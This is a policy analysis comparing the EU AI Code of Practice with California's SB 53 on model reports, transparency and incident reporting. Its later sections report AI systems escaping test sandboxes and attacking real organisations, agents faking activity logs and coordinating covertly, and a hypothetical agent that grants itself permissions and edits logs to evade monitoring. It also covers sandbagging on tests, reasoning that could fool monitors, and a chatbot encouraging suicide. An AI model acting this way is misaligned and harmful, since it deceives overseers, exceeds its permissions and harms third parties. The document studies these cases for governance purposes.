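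Suspecting a test does not always change how a model behaves. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. In hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, it found signs that the models suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but across the study suspicion did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably meant to pour a liquid as part of the test, and it carried out the unsafe instruction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, also treats recognising a test and behaving differently in it as separate questions.

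These findings weaken some conclusions much more than others. If a model completes a cyberattack in a test, it is capable of one, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is less informative because the model may have underperformed on purpose, though evaluators can reduce that risk by retraining the model or giving it better tools. A low rate of deception or sabotage is the least reliable result, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Behavioural tests are therefore a better basis for decisions about weapons and cyberattacks than about loss of control.

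The Code partly addresses Seth and Sankarapu's criticism by giving evaluators access to a model's activations, but only "as appropriate". SB 53 does not provide for such access. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which simple detectors trained on activations caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate, but they don't consider such methods mature enough to be relied on alone. Their criticism of SB 53 is partly misplaced, because the law requires an account of what the developer did rather than proof that a model is safe, though readers may mistake the account for proof.

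The Code requires signatories to take information about serious incidents into account when they estimate risk. Evidence from outside planned measurements can correct an estimate. In 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

An example from Vishwarupe and colleagues shows how this affects a release decision. A model schemes in 5% of test cases, and the limit for real use is 10%. Other evidence indicates that it schemes 20 percentage points more often when it does not recognise a test, so the expected rate in real use is 25%. A signatory with this evidence would have to include it in its assessment and could not release the model under that limit without further safeguards. A developer bound only by SB 53 could compare 5% with 10% and release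 the model, provided that its framework set out that method and the developer did not mislead the public about the risk.

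## Reports on each model and what the public gets to see

A company that releases a model under both regimes has to report on it twice. As a signatory of the Code, it gives the AI Office a Model Report containing its evidence and reasoning almost in full. Under SB 53, it publishes a much shorter transparency report. The AI Office therefore receives much more information than any authority in California, but SB 53 guarantees the public more than the Code does.

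### What each report contains

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists the contents of a Model Report in Measures 7.1 to 7.5. SB 53 sets out the transparency report in section 22757.12(c). The right-hand column below shows the version for large frontier developers.

| | Model Report | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The AI Office | Anyone |
| The model | Architecture, training, past and expected uses, versions, the principles it should follow, its system prompt (standing instructions) | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions |
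| Evaluations | All results relevant to systemic risk, with methods, scoring and samples | Summaries of the assessments and their results |
| Reasons for release | A detailed justification, and the foreseeable conditions in which it would no longer hold | Not required |
| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, the access they had, why the company chose them | The extent of their involvement |
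| Safeguards | Every safety and security measure, with the limits of the safety measures | Other steps under the company's framework |
| Next six months | Development plans, expected changes in capability, new safeguards | Not required |
| Permitted redactions | Only those that national security laws require | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws |

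The Code's rule on samples shows how different the two reports are. For each relevant evaluation, the signatory must include at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents the company from choosing flattering ones, but five samples can still miss infrequent errors. If an automatic grader wrongly marks 30% of a model's answers as harmless, five random samples have an 83% chance of including at least one of the errors. If the grader is wrong 5% of the time, the chance falls to 23%, and the AI Office would need about 60 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. The Code lets the Office ask for more samples.

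The signatory must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place to its risk when evaluators have brought out its full capabilities. A regulator can then see how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

Under Measure 7.5, a signatory must tell the AI Office about anything in its work that materially changes the wider risk landscape. The Code's examples include a more efficient architecture, new ways of improving capabilities, and methods that make it easier to train a model across many sites. Such information is commercially valuable and few companies would willingly publish it, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to what the AI Office receives. The Code also acknowledges that plans may change, so a company is not committing to carry out the six-month plan it describes.

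The transparency report can be very short, because SB 53 does not define a "summary". A large developer could touch on all four required summaries in one sentence, saying that it tested the model for each catastrophic risk as its framework describes, that the model stayed below every threshold, that an outside firm ran some of the cyber tests, and that the usual filters are on. The Attorney General could object that "below every threshold" is a conclusion and not a summary of results, but the developer can avoid this objection by printing each score beside its threshold. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures.

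### When the reports are due

In California, the developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys the model. In the EU, the signatory must normally give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification for proceeding and any material changes to the risk landscape, but it can leave out the detailed test results.

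Suppose a company releases a model in the EU and California on Monday 1 March 2027 and uses the whole extension. Its transparency report must be online that day, with a summary of the risk assessments. The AI Office gets the interim report but might not get the full evidence until 22 March. For three weeks, the public in California could have a summary of test results that the AI Office has not yet received in full. The extension applies only to the document, and the company must still finish its full assessment before the release.

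The rules on updates differ more. Under the EU Code, a signatory must update its Model Report when its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. SB 53 requires a new transparency report when the developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. If researchers publish a reliable way around a model's weapons filter, the signatory probably has to reassess the risk and update its Model Report. SB 53 does not require a new transparency report here, because the model hasn't changed, but the company could face penalties if it keeps telling the public that the filter works.

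The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for an update after an outside event. If the company itself changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the assessment and the update before releasing the change. The company must give the AI Office access to any update within five business days of approving it.

Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, on the basis of a full assessment. Suppose the company gives its March model a new web-browsing tool in June and concludes that the tool does not undermine its case for release. It still owes the AI Office an updated report by 1 September, because the model can now do things it could not do in March. No periodic update is due if:

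- the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every identified risk.

The first exception means that a company does not have to reassess an unchanged model every six months merely because time has passed.

### Publication, redaction and retention

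A large frontier developer must publish its California framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website. It may redact the framework or a transparency report only where necessary on one of the grounds in the table above. The developer must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. For example, it could write that it left out the names of two monitoring tools because attackers might look for ways around them.

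The redaction rule protects readers of the framework better than readers of the transparency report. A company that cuts three paragraphs from its framework must say so. But the transparency report contains summaries, and a company can reduce 40 pages of biology results to two sentences without redacting anything or having to explain what it omitted. It would still risk violating the ban on misleading statements if it summarised nine reassuring results and left out an alarming tenth.

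No California official routinely receives the unredacted text of either document. The developer must keep the redacted information for five years, but this rule does not cover test data it never included in the document.

Signatories must keep more records than California requires, and keep them longer. They must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety measures for at least ten years after placing the model on the market, and provide them to the AI Office on request. For the model released on 1 March 2027, that period ends in March 2037, whereas California's five years would end in 2032 if they run from publication. Signatories must also keep track of their key risk decisions and their reasons for relying on particular methods, though they may wait for a request before compiling this material.

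The Code guarantees the public much less. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory must publish summaries of its EU Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The signatory makes that judgement first, and could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has everything. But others can help reduce risk too. If a filter works poorly in Portuguese, companies that build products for Brazilian or Portuguese customers need to know, and outside scientists may notice a flaw in a test that the regulator missed. The Code also directs signatories to interpret its provisions in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. That favours publishing information about the Portuguese filter, but not details of how a company protects its model weights.

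Under the Code, a signatory does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. If all its models meet that test, it does not have to publish a summary of its Framework either. When a summary is necessary, the signatory may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published, and the Code does not require it to mark or explain what it left out.

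A European summary can cover subjects that a Californian one omits. When Measure 10.2 applies, the published text must give a high-level description of the results for systemic risks, which include harmful manipulation. A company can meet both sets of publication duties by publishing its California framework, with permitted redactions, and a single report on each model that covers both the Code's risks and California's.

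### A system card measured against both lists

SB 53 lets a developer put the required information in a larger document, such as a system card. Anthropic publishes a long system card with each major model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, is dated 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and found no meaningful difference between its opening section and those of earlier cards. That section matters most for SB 53's basic facts, so the September card is also a good guide to the November card on those points.

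| Required by SB 53 | In the cards | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Address on the cover | Yes |
| Way to contact the developer | Link to a support page | Yes |
| Release date | Date on the cover, not labelled as the release date | Probably |
| Languages | "Multilingual", with quality varying by language; results of two multilingual tests | Doubtful |
| Types of output | Text only | Yes |
| Intended uses | General use for Fable; Mythos for vetted users | Probably |
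| Restrictions on use | Link to the Usage Policy; descriptions of the safeguards and of who can get Mythos | Yes, partly by link |
| Risk assessments | Sections on chemical and biological weapons, autonomy, misalignment and cyberattacks | Yes |
| Results | Conclusions for each area, with detailed scores | Yes |
| Outside evaluators | Most tests run in-house; separate sections on external testing | Yes |
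| Other steps under the framework | Outside evaluators' part in risk and launch decisions, among others | Yes |

The language entry is the weakest. The Legislature required disclosure of "the languages supported by the frontier model", but a reader who wants to know whether Anthropic's model supports Swahili cannot tell from the word "multilingual". The company may reasonably reply that a general model has no fixed list of supported languages. It could resolve this with little effort by listing the languages it has tested and noting that the model often works in others.

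Anthropic can also cite its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for its access rules, which let anyone use Fable but require organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos. It would be safer to include such facts in the card as well, so that one document contains the whole transparency report.

Anthropic discloses far more in these cards than SB 53 requires. It could remove most of the pages without breaching section 22757.12(c), unless it has promised the longer version in its own framework. The extra detail matters more for the Model Report, which Anthropic could partly build from it.

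| Measure | Relevant material in the September card | Also required, but without a section in the card |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1: description | Outline of training, the two configurations, a link to the principles Claude should follow | Architecture, system prompt |
| 7.2: reasons for proceeding | Risk conclusions and some of the reasoning behind them | Conditions in which the justification would fail |
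| 7.3: evidence and safeguards | Test methods and results, attacks on safeguards | Random samples, protection of the weights, plans for six months |
| 7.4: external reports | Accounts of outside testing | The evaluators' own reports, outside security reviews |
| 7.5: wider changes | Tests of whether the model can control its written reasoning | New architectures or training methods |

Some items in the right-hand column may appear in passing elsewhere in the card, and Anthropic can supply the rest separately. The Code lets a signatory refer to reports it has already given the AI Office. A signatory can also submit a single Model Report for several models when it cannot explain its risk work on one model without referring to the others.

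One result in the September card shows why the AI Office would want more than a card. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of the model without refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are plausible, but a weak test can also underestimate a model, and the result alone doesn't show whether this one scored the model too high or too low. With random transcripts and scoring details, a regulator could check whether the simulated targets were unusually easy to persuade. SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to report this result, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out manipulation.

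In the November card, Anthropic described an exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems. As Mowshowitz quotes it, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 14 of 16 in one about rare earths thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very useful for reading literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new.

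Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have crossed it. A developer can satisfy SB 53 with a summary that leaves this out. Measure 7.2 comes close to requiring it, because the signatory must describe the foreseeable conditions in which its justification would fail. Anthropic might, for instance, tell the AI Office that it would reconsider if several teams scored above 6 for feasibility. The public would learn this only if Anthropic chose to publish it or had to include it in a summary under Measure 10.2.

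The two regimes also treat corrections differently. Anthropic added a dated list of changes to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after issuing it in June. The original card had the wrong model name on several figures and misreported the setting at which Fable did best in one test. SB 53 does not require such a list, so a developer could replace the file without one. Under the EU Code, an updated Model Report needs the same kind of changelog as an updated Framework.

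### Models that only the company uses

If only a large frontier developer's own staff use a model, the developer must send Cal OES confidential summaries of its risk assessments instead of publishing a transparency report. It must send them every three months unless it notifies Cal OES in writing of another reasonable schedule.

A developer only has to summarise assessments it has made, so a company that assessed nothing in a quarter has nothing to report. SB 53 sets no minimum number of assessments, so the number depends on what the developer's framework promises. Developers can also choose a reporting schedule, but an annual one would be hard to call reasonable for a company that released models as quickly as Anthropic, which released Fable 5.2 only ten weeks after Fable 5.1. At that pace, a company could adopt and replace several internal models between summaries.

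Anthropic's "Model 2" is an example of a model that stayed inside a company. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), staff were using it heavily by August to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic considered it a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. If Model 2 exceeded California's computing threshold, Anthropic had to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use, but SB 53 did not require a public report. The public learned about the model because Anthropic described it in a Risk Report, which it publishes under its own safety policy.

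The Code also covers internal use, but the deadline for a first Model Report depends on placing the model on the market, so a signatory that never releases a model may never reach that deadline. The AI Office can still learn about such a model indirectly. In the report on a released model, the signatory must describe any versions of it in use, whether or not customers can buy them, and how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The six-month plan must cover the use of other AI models in further development, the kind of work Anthropic's staff gave Model 2.

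Cal OES may learn about an internal model before the AI Office does. Suppose a company's engineers start using a new model in January 2027 and the company releases it in October. Under the default schedule, Cal OES should have a summary of any risk assessment by about April and two more before the release. The AI Office might have only a general description of the company's plans, from the report on an earlier model, until the full Model Report arrives in October, nine months after the engineers started using the model. That report would be far more detailed than the summaries Cal OES received.

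### How withheld evidence can change a judgement

Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report with redactions and let METR read the internal version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, arguing that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the damage.

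In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and to Anthropic's efforts to train the models to behave well. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to believe its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

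The withheld examples did not change the rating, but they changed what a reader should expect from the next model. A reader who thinks monitoring keeps the risk low will expect it to stay low as models improve, provided the monitoring continues, while one who thinks limited ability keeps it low will expect it to rise with every more capable model. A transparency report that gave only the rating could be accurate without showing readers which view the evidence supports.

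METR had more access for a second assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and saw the private report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. In the Mythos 5.2 card a few days later, Anthropic decided not to treat its threshold for automated research as crossed, and Mowshowitz disagreed with that decision.

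According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check that evidence. Seeing it might not settle the dispute, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

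Under SB 53, a developer could redact such evidence from a required document if it was a trade secret, provided it described and justified the redaction. Under the Code, it could remove the evidence from a public summary for commercial reasons without explanation, but it could not redact a Model Report for those reasons. The AI Office still would not automatically see everything METR saw, because a Model Report covers a model the company is releasing, and much of METR's evidence came from research inside the company.

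Neither regime required METR's reviews, and the terms agreed for them affected what the public could learn. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the text. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. If Anthropic had used the veto, the public might never have known that the review existed. In November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

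## Which incidents must be reported, and how fast

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that a California official told legislators the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The results differed mainly because the two regimes define a reportable incident differently.

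### California's four critical safety incidents

Under SB 53, a *critical safety incident* is one of four kinds of event:

1. Someone accesses, alters or removes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

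The first and third kinds of incident require an injury, but SB 53 sets no minimum severity. If an agent running warehouse robots ignores an order to stop and a robot breaks a worker's finger, the developer probably has to report the incident.

The second kind is harder to interpret. LawAI reads it as covering only harm above the 50-casualty or $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk. If a model gave expert help with a nerve agent attack that was meant to kill hundreds but killed 12, the attack would not be a critical safety incident on LawAI's reading. The opposing argument is that a risk of mass death materialised, and the law sets no separate minimum for the resulting harm. LawAI's reading fits the definition better, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

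Only the fourth kind of incident requires no harm. Developers must report incidents only for models above the computing threshold, though SB 53 encourages them to report incidents involving smaller ones.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
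- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU Code, a single death is enough to make an incident reportable, even if the harm does not come from a systemic risk. A broken finger probably would not count, because it is hardly serious harm to health.

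LawAI points out a gap in this definition, which refers to AI *systems* even though Article 55 applies the reporting duty to providers of *models*. In the Act's terms, a model is a component, and a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot. The Act originally covered only systems. Legislators added the rules on models after the release of ChatGPT but left the definition of a serious incident unchanged.

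The gap matters little when a chatbot gives fatal advice, because the chatbot is a system, but it matters a good deal for hacking. LawAI explains that "property" in this definition appears to mean physical objects. An attack that steals data without damaging equipment might therefore fall outside the definition, unless it disrupts critical infrastructure or infringes fundamental rights.

The Commission's guidelines fill the gap by also counting serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure. Commitment 9 of the Code, on serious incidents, also sets a deadline for reporting them. LawAI supports this extension because the reporting duty exists to inform the AI Office about systemic risks, and the EU's Court of Justice considers a provision's purpose and context as well as its wording. A company could reply that the Act's list of harms is closed and that the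 Commission cannot extend it through guidelines. No court has ruled on this. The objection would be of little use to a signatory, which has committed to the Code's list, but a non-signatory such as Meta could raise it.

It is also unclear whether the model must be the target of the breach or can be the attacker. The guidelines' phrase "related to the model" could suggest that it must be the target. LawAI answers that the model can be the attacker, because both texts mention *self-exfiltration*, where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The Code supports this reading more clearly, because its deadline applies when the involvement of a signatory's model "led to" a breach.

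Neither text defines "serious". The Code uses "including" to introduce exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks as examples, and its glossary treats such examples as the minimum that a term covers. Taken literally, this would make every cyberattack a serious breach, even one phishing email that a customer wrote with the model's help, so the signatory must still judge how serious an attack was. In the Hugging Face case, LawAI cites the number of agents, their escape from isolation and their falsified records.

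### The deadlines

SB 53 has one ordinary deadline and one for emergencies. The Code sets its deadlines by type of harm.

| Event | SB 53 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | No separate deadline |
| Any other critical safety incident | 15 days, to Cal OES | Depends on the harm |
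| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if it is a critical safety incident | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Only if it is a critical safety incident | 5 days |
| Death of a person | Only if it is a critical safety incident | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | Only if it is a critical safety incident | 15 days |
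| Updates | Optional | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
| Final report | None | Within 60 days of resolution |

The Code's reporting deadlines appear to be in calendar days, since it uses "business days" elsewhere but not here. It allows later initial reports only in exceptional circumstances.

In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. Under the Code, the reporting period begins when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Suppose a company reads on 1 March that a power station has suffered permanent damage, and on 9 March finds customer logs that suggest its model was involved. Its first report to the AI Office is due on 11 March.

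California's 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If thieves have stolen a model's weights and are about to use them in an attack, but nobody has been hurt, the theft does not yet meet that definition and the 24-hour period has not started, though any sensible company would still call the police. When the rule does apply, the developer must tell an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police. SB 53 is not entirely clear on whether this report replaces the 15-day report to Cal OES, so making both is safer.

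Some published comparisons with SB 53 mistakenly use Article 73 of the AI Act instead of the Code of Practice. Article 73 governs *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants. The two are easy to confuse because both have deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days. But Article 73 reports go to national market surveillance authorities, and it has no five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. A model developer that relied on such a comparison could miss the five-day deadline, which is the one it is most likely to need.

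### What the reports contain and who sees them

A report to Cal OES needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not authorize Cal OES to require a technical investigation or a follow-up.

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the initial report must cover seven points:

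- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm and the people affected;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the available evidence of the model's involvement;
- the signatory's response;
- anything it recommends that the authorities do.

The final report must also contain a *root cause analysis*, which describes the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. The report must include related patterns from monitoring, such as data on *near misses*, situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. If the signatory does not yet know something, it says so in the report.

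Suppose an agent ignores an order to stop and seriously injures two people. The developer could report this to Cal OES in three sentences, but the AI Office should eventually learn what instructions the agent had, how it responded to them and why the order failed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation, so the analysis would still be the company's own account.

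A signatory to the EU Code of Practice must keep its incident records for at least five years. SB 53 sets no retention period for incident evidence, and LawAI recommends adding one.

Neither regime makes individual reports public. California exempts them from its Public Records Act. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share the reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. In the EU, the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply, though LawAI notes that regulators could use Article 78(5) to share information with their American counterparts.

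California gives the public an annual summary of incident reports that does not identify the companies. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. LawAI objects that Cal OES cannot pass a report to other developers whose models might fail in the same way. GovAI similarly objects that the EU does not require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents.

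The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. SB 53 has no such provision, so a company's lawyers might be more cautious about reporting a doubtful case under it.

In California, members of the public can report incidents through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but Cal OES only has to review the developers' reports. Signatories to the EU Code must help users, and companies that build on their models, report incidents to the signatory or to the authorities.

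### Stolen weights, with nobody hurt

The answers for this and the following cases are interpretations of the two texts. No court has ruled on any of them, and the only official view so far concerns the attack on Hugging Face.

Suppose a company discovers that a contractor copied the weights of its best model to a private server a month ago. SB 53 does not require the company to report the theft if no death or injury has resulted. San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators had weakened the duty to report hacking so that it applies only when physical harm occurs, whereas New York's bill also covered potential harm.

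If the thieves later use the model in an attack that injures someone, the theft becomes a critical safety incident. The company then has 15 days from discovering this to report it, which is too late for the state to prevent the attack.

A signatory has five days to tell the AI Office about the theft. The Code's definition of exfiltration covers unauthorised access to the weights as well as their transfer, so the company cannot wait until it has proved that the contractor took a complete copy.

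SB 53's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly, including theft of model weights that results in damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not add to what the company must report.

### A model that deceives its developer's monitoring

Suppose a coding agent used inside the company gives itself extra permissions, then edits its activity log so that the monitoring software does not detect the change. This happens outside testing, and nobody is harmed.

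The incident meets most of the conditions in California's fourth category, because the agent deceived its developer to get around monitoring, and did so outside a test. The remaining condition is that its behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer should report the incident if the agent sought the permissions to reach the company's model weights, but the case for reporting is much weaker if it was hiding a failed software test to make its work look better. LawAI argues that developers cannot make this judgement with confidence. The condition also gives a company that would rather not report a defensible reason not to.

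SB 53 is stricter than the Code on this point. The same event is probably not a serious incident in the EU, because it has not led to any of the listed harms. It would be one if the agent had copied out the weights or broken into another system. Otherwise it is at most a near miss. The signatory must consider near misses when it assesses risk, but a near miss alone does not require a report.

### One user's death

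A man kills himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot that encouraged him to do so. His family sends the transcripts to the developer.

SB 53 most likely does not require a report. The death falls far short of a catastrophe, so the only reportable category that might apply is loss of control that causes death. A harmful answer is more naturally a failure of safeguards than a loss of control, since the developer could still correct the chatbot or switch it off at any time. But the Legislature did not define loss of control, and someone could argue that a chatbot is out of control when it breaks its developer's rules against encouraging suicide.

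In the EU, the developer has ten days to report the death after it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to it, even indirectly. If the man had survived with serious injuries, the deadline would be 15 days. The Code expressly applies that deadline to serious harm to mental health too.

Causation can be difficult to judge. A developer with hundreds of millions of users will learn of many people who used its chatbot shortly before they died. Use alone does not suggest a causal link, but transcripts in which the model encouraged a suicidal man plainly do. If several similar deaths occur within the reporting period, the signatory can cover them in one report, as long as it meets the deadline for the first death.

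### Models that broke out of tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January after it failed to abort its task.
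- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into third parties' accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real.

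None of these seems to be a critical safety incident under SB 53. Anthropic reported no injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. On deception, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what the models had done, but it also found that Mythos 5's written reasoning would have persuaded one of its newer monitors that the environment was simulated. That is a serious weakness. However, SB 53's test is whether the model uses deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring, and reasoning biased towards finishing a task does not clearly meet it.

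The case for reporting the Hugging Face attack was stronger. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a secret message board, around 700 joined the attack, and some faked parts of their activity logs. This looks like deception of the developer. It happened during a test, but SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", and OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty.

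Even so, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The most likely reason is the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk. Another possible reason is that the main model was not a frontier model, since LawAI could not confirm from public data whether it exceeded 10^26 operations. Snow's statement is the best evidence of how Cal OES reads the law, but it is not a ruling. The Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, has announced his own investigation of the attack.

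A model's break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code if a model can count as the attacker and the breach is serious enough. Mythos 5's attack probably qualifies, since it spread malicious software through a public library and reached a real company's database. The Opus 4.7 attack might also involve fundamental rights if the user data included Europeans' personal details. It is less clear whether the internal model's attack qualifies, because the model stopped on its own, though only after entering other people's accounts.

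A developer that checks its records less carefully gets later reporting deadlines under both regimes. Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, but the scan missed some, and the company found the January incident only in August. If the Code's five-day deadline applied, the five days began in August, seven months after the attack. The Code requires signatories to look for incidents, and LawAI wants California to require reasonable detection procedures too.

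Some unintended actions fall below both thresholds. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that could not load a practice form during testing and instead used the real one on a US State Department website. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised, so there was no serious harm and probably no cybersecurity breach. Anthropic reported the episode to the government anyway.

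### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

Even a break-in serious enough to report is reportable under the AI Act only if the Act applies to the test in which it happened, and the research exemption in Article 2(8) covers work on a model before its release. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that some lawyers think this puts the break-ins outside the Act. On this view, testing an unreleased model is exactly what the exemption describes, and the exemption still applies if an accident happens during the test. Anthropic's incidents all occurred in evaluations that it regularly runs before release.

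LawAI argues that testing a model with reduced safeguards does not take it outside the Act, because the Act requires adversarial testing. This argument is persuasive for a model already on the market, but less so for an unreleased one, since the duty to test may not have begun.

In some cases, a model's release date helps determine whether the Act applies. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, on 9 July, before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. But a model can cause a serious incident indirectly, so LawAI concludes that Sol's involvement brought the attack within the Act and that the report had to cover the internal model too. LawAI also cites authors who think that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, with enforcement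 postponed until its release.

The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. By any ordinary standard, a model that attacks real companies over the open internet is operating in those conditions. Anthropic could argue that it meant to run a simulation and that a mistake does not change the kind of test it was. That argument does not apply to a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

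On balance, the exemption is a weak defence for a model already on the market at the time of the attack. It is stronger for a model the company released after the attack, and strongest for one it never releases, such as Anthropic's internal research model. The Commission's planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI may produce the first official answer. Companies' reporting already seems to vary from case to case. LawAI notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, another public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

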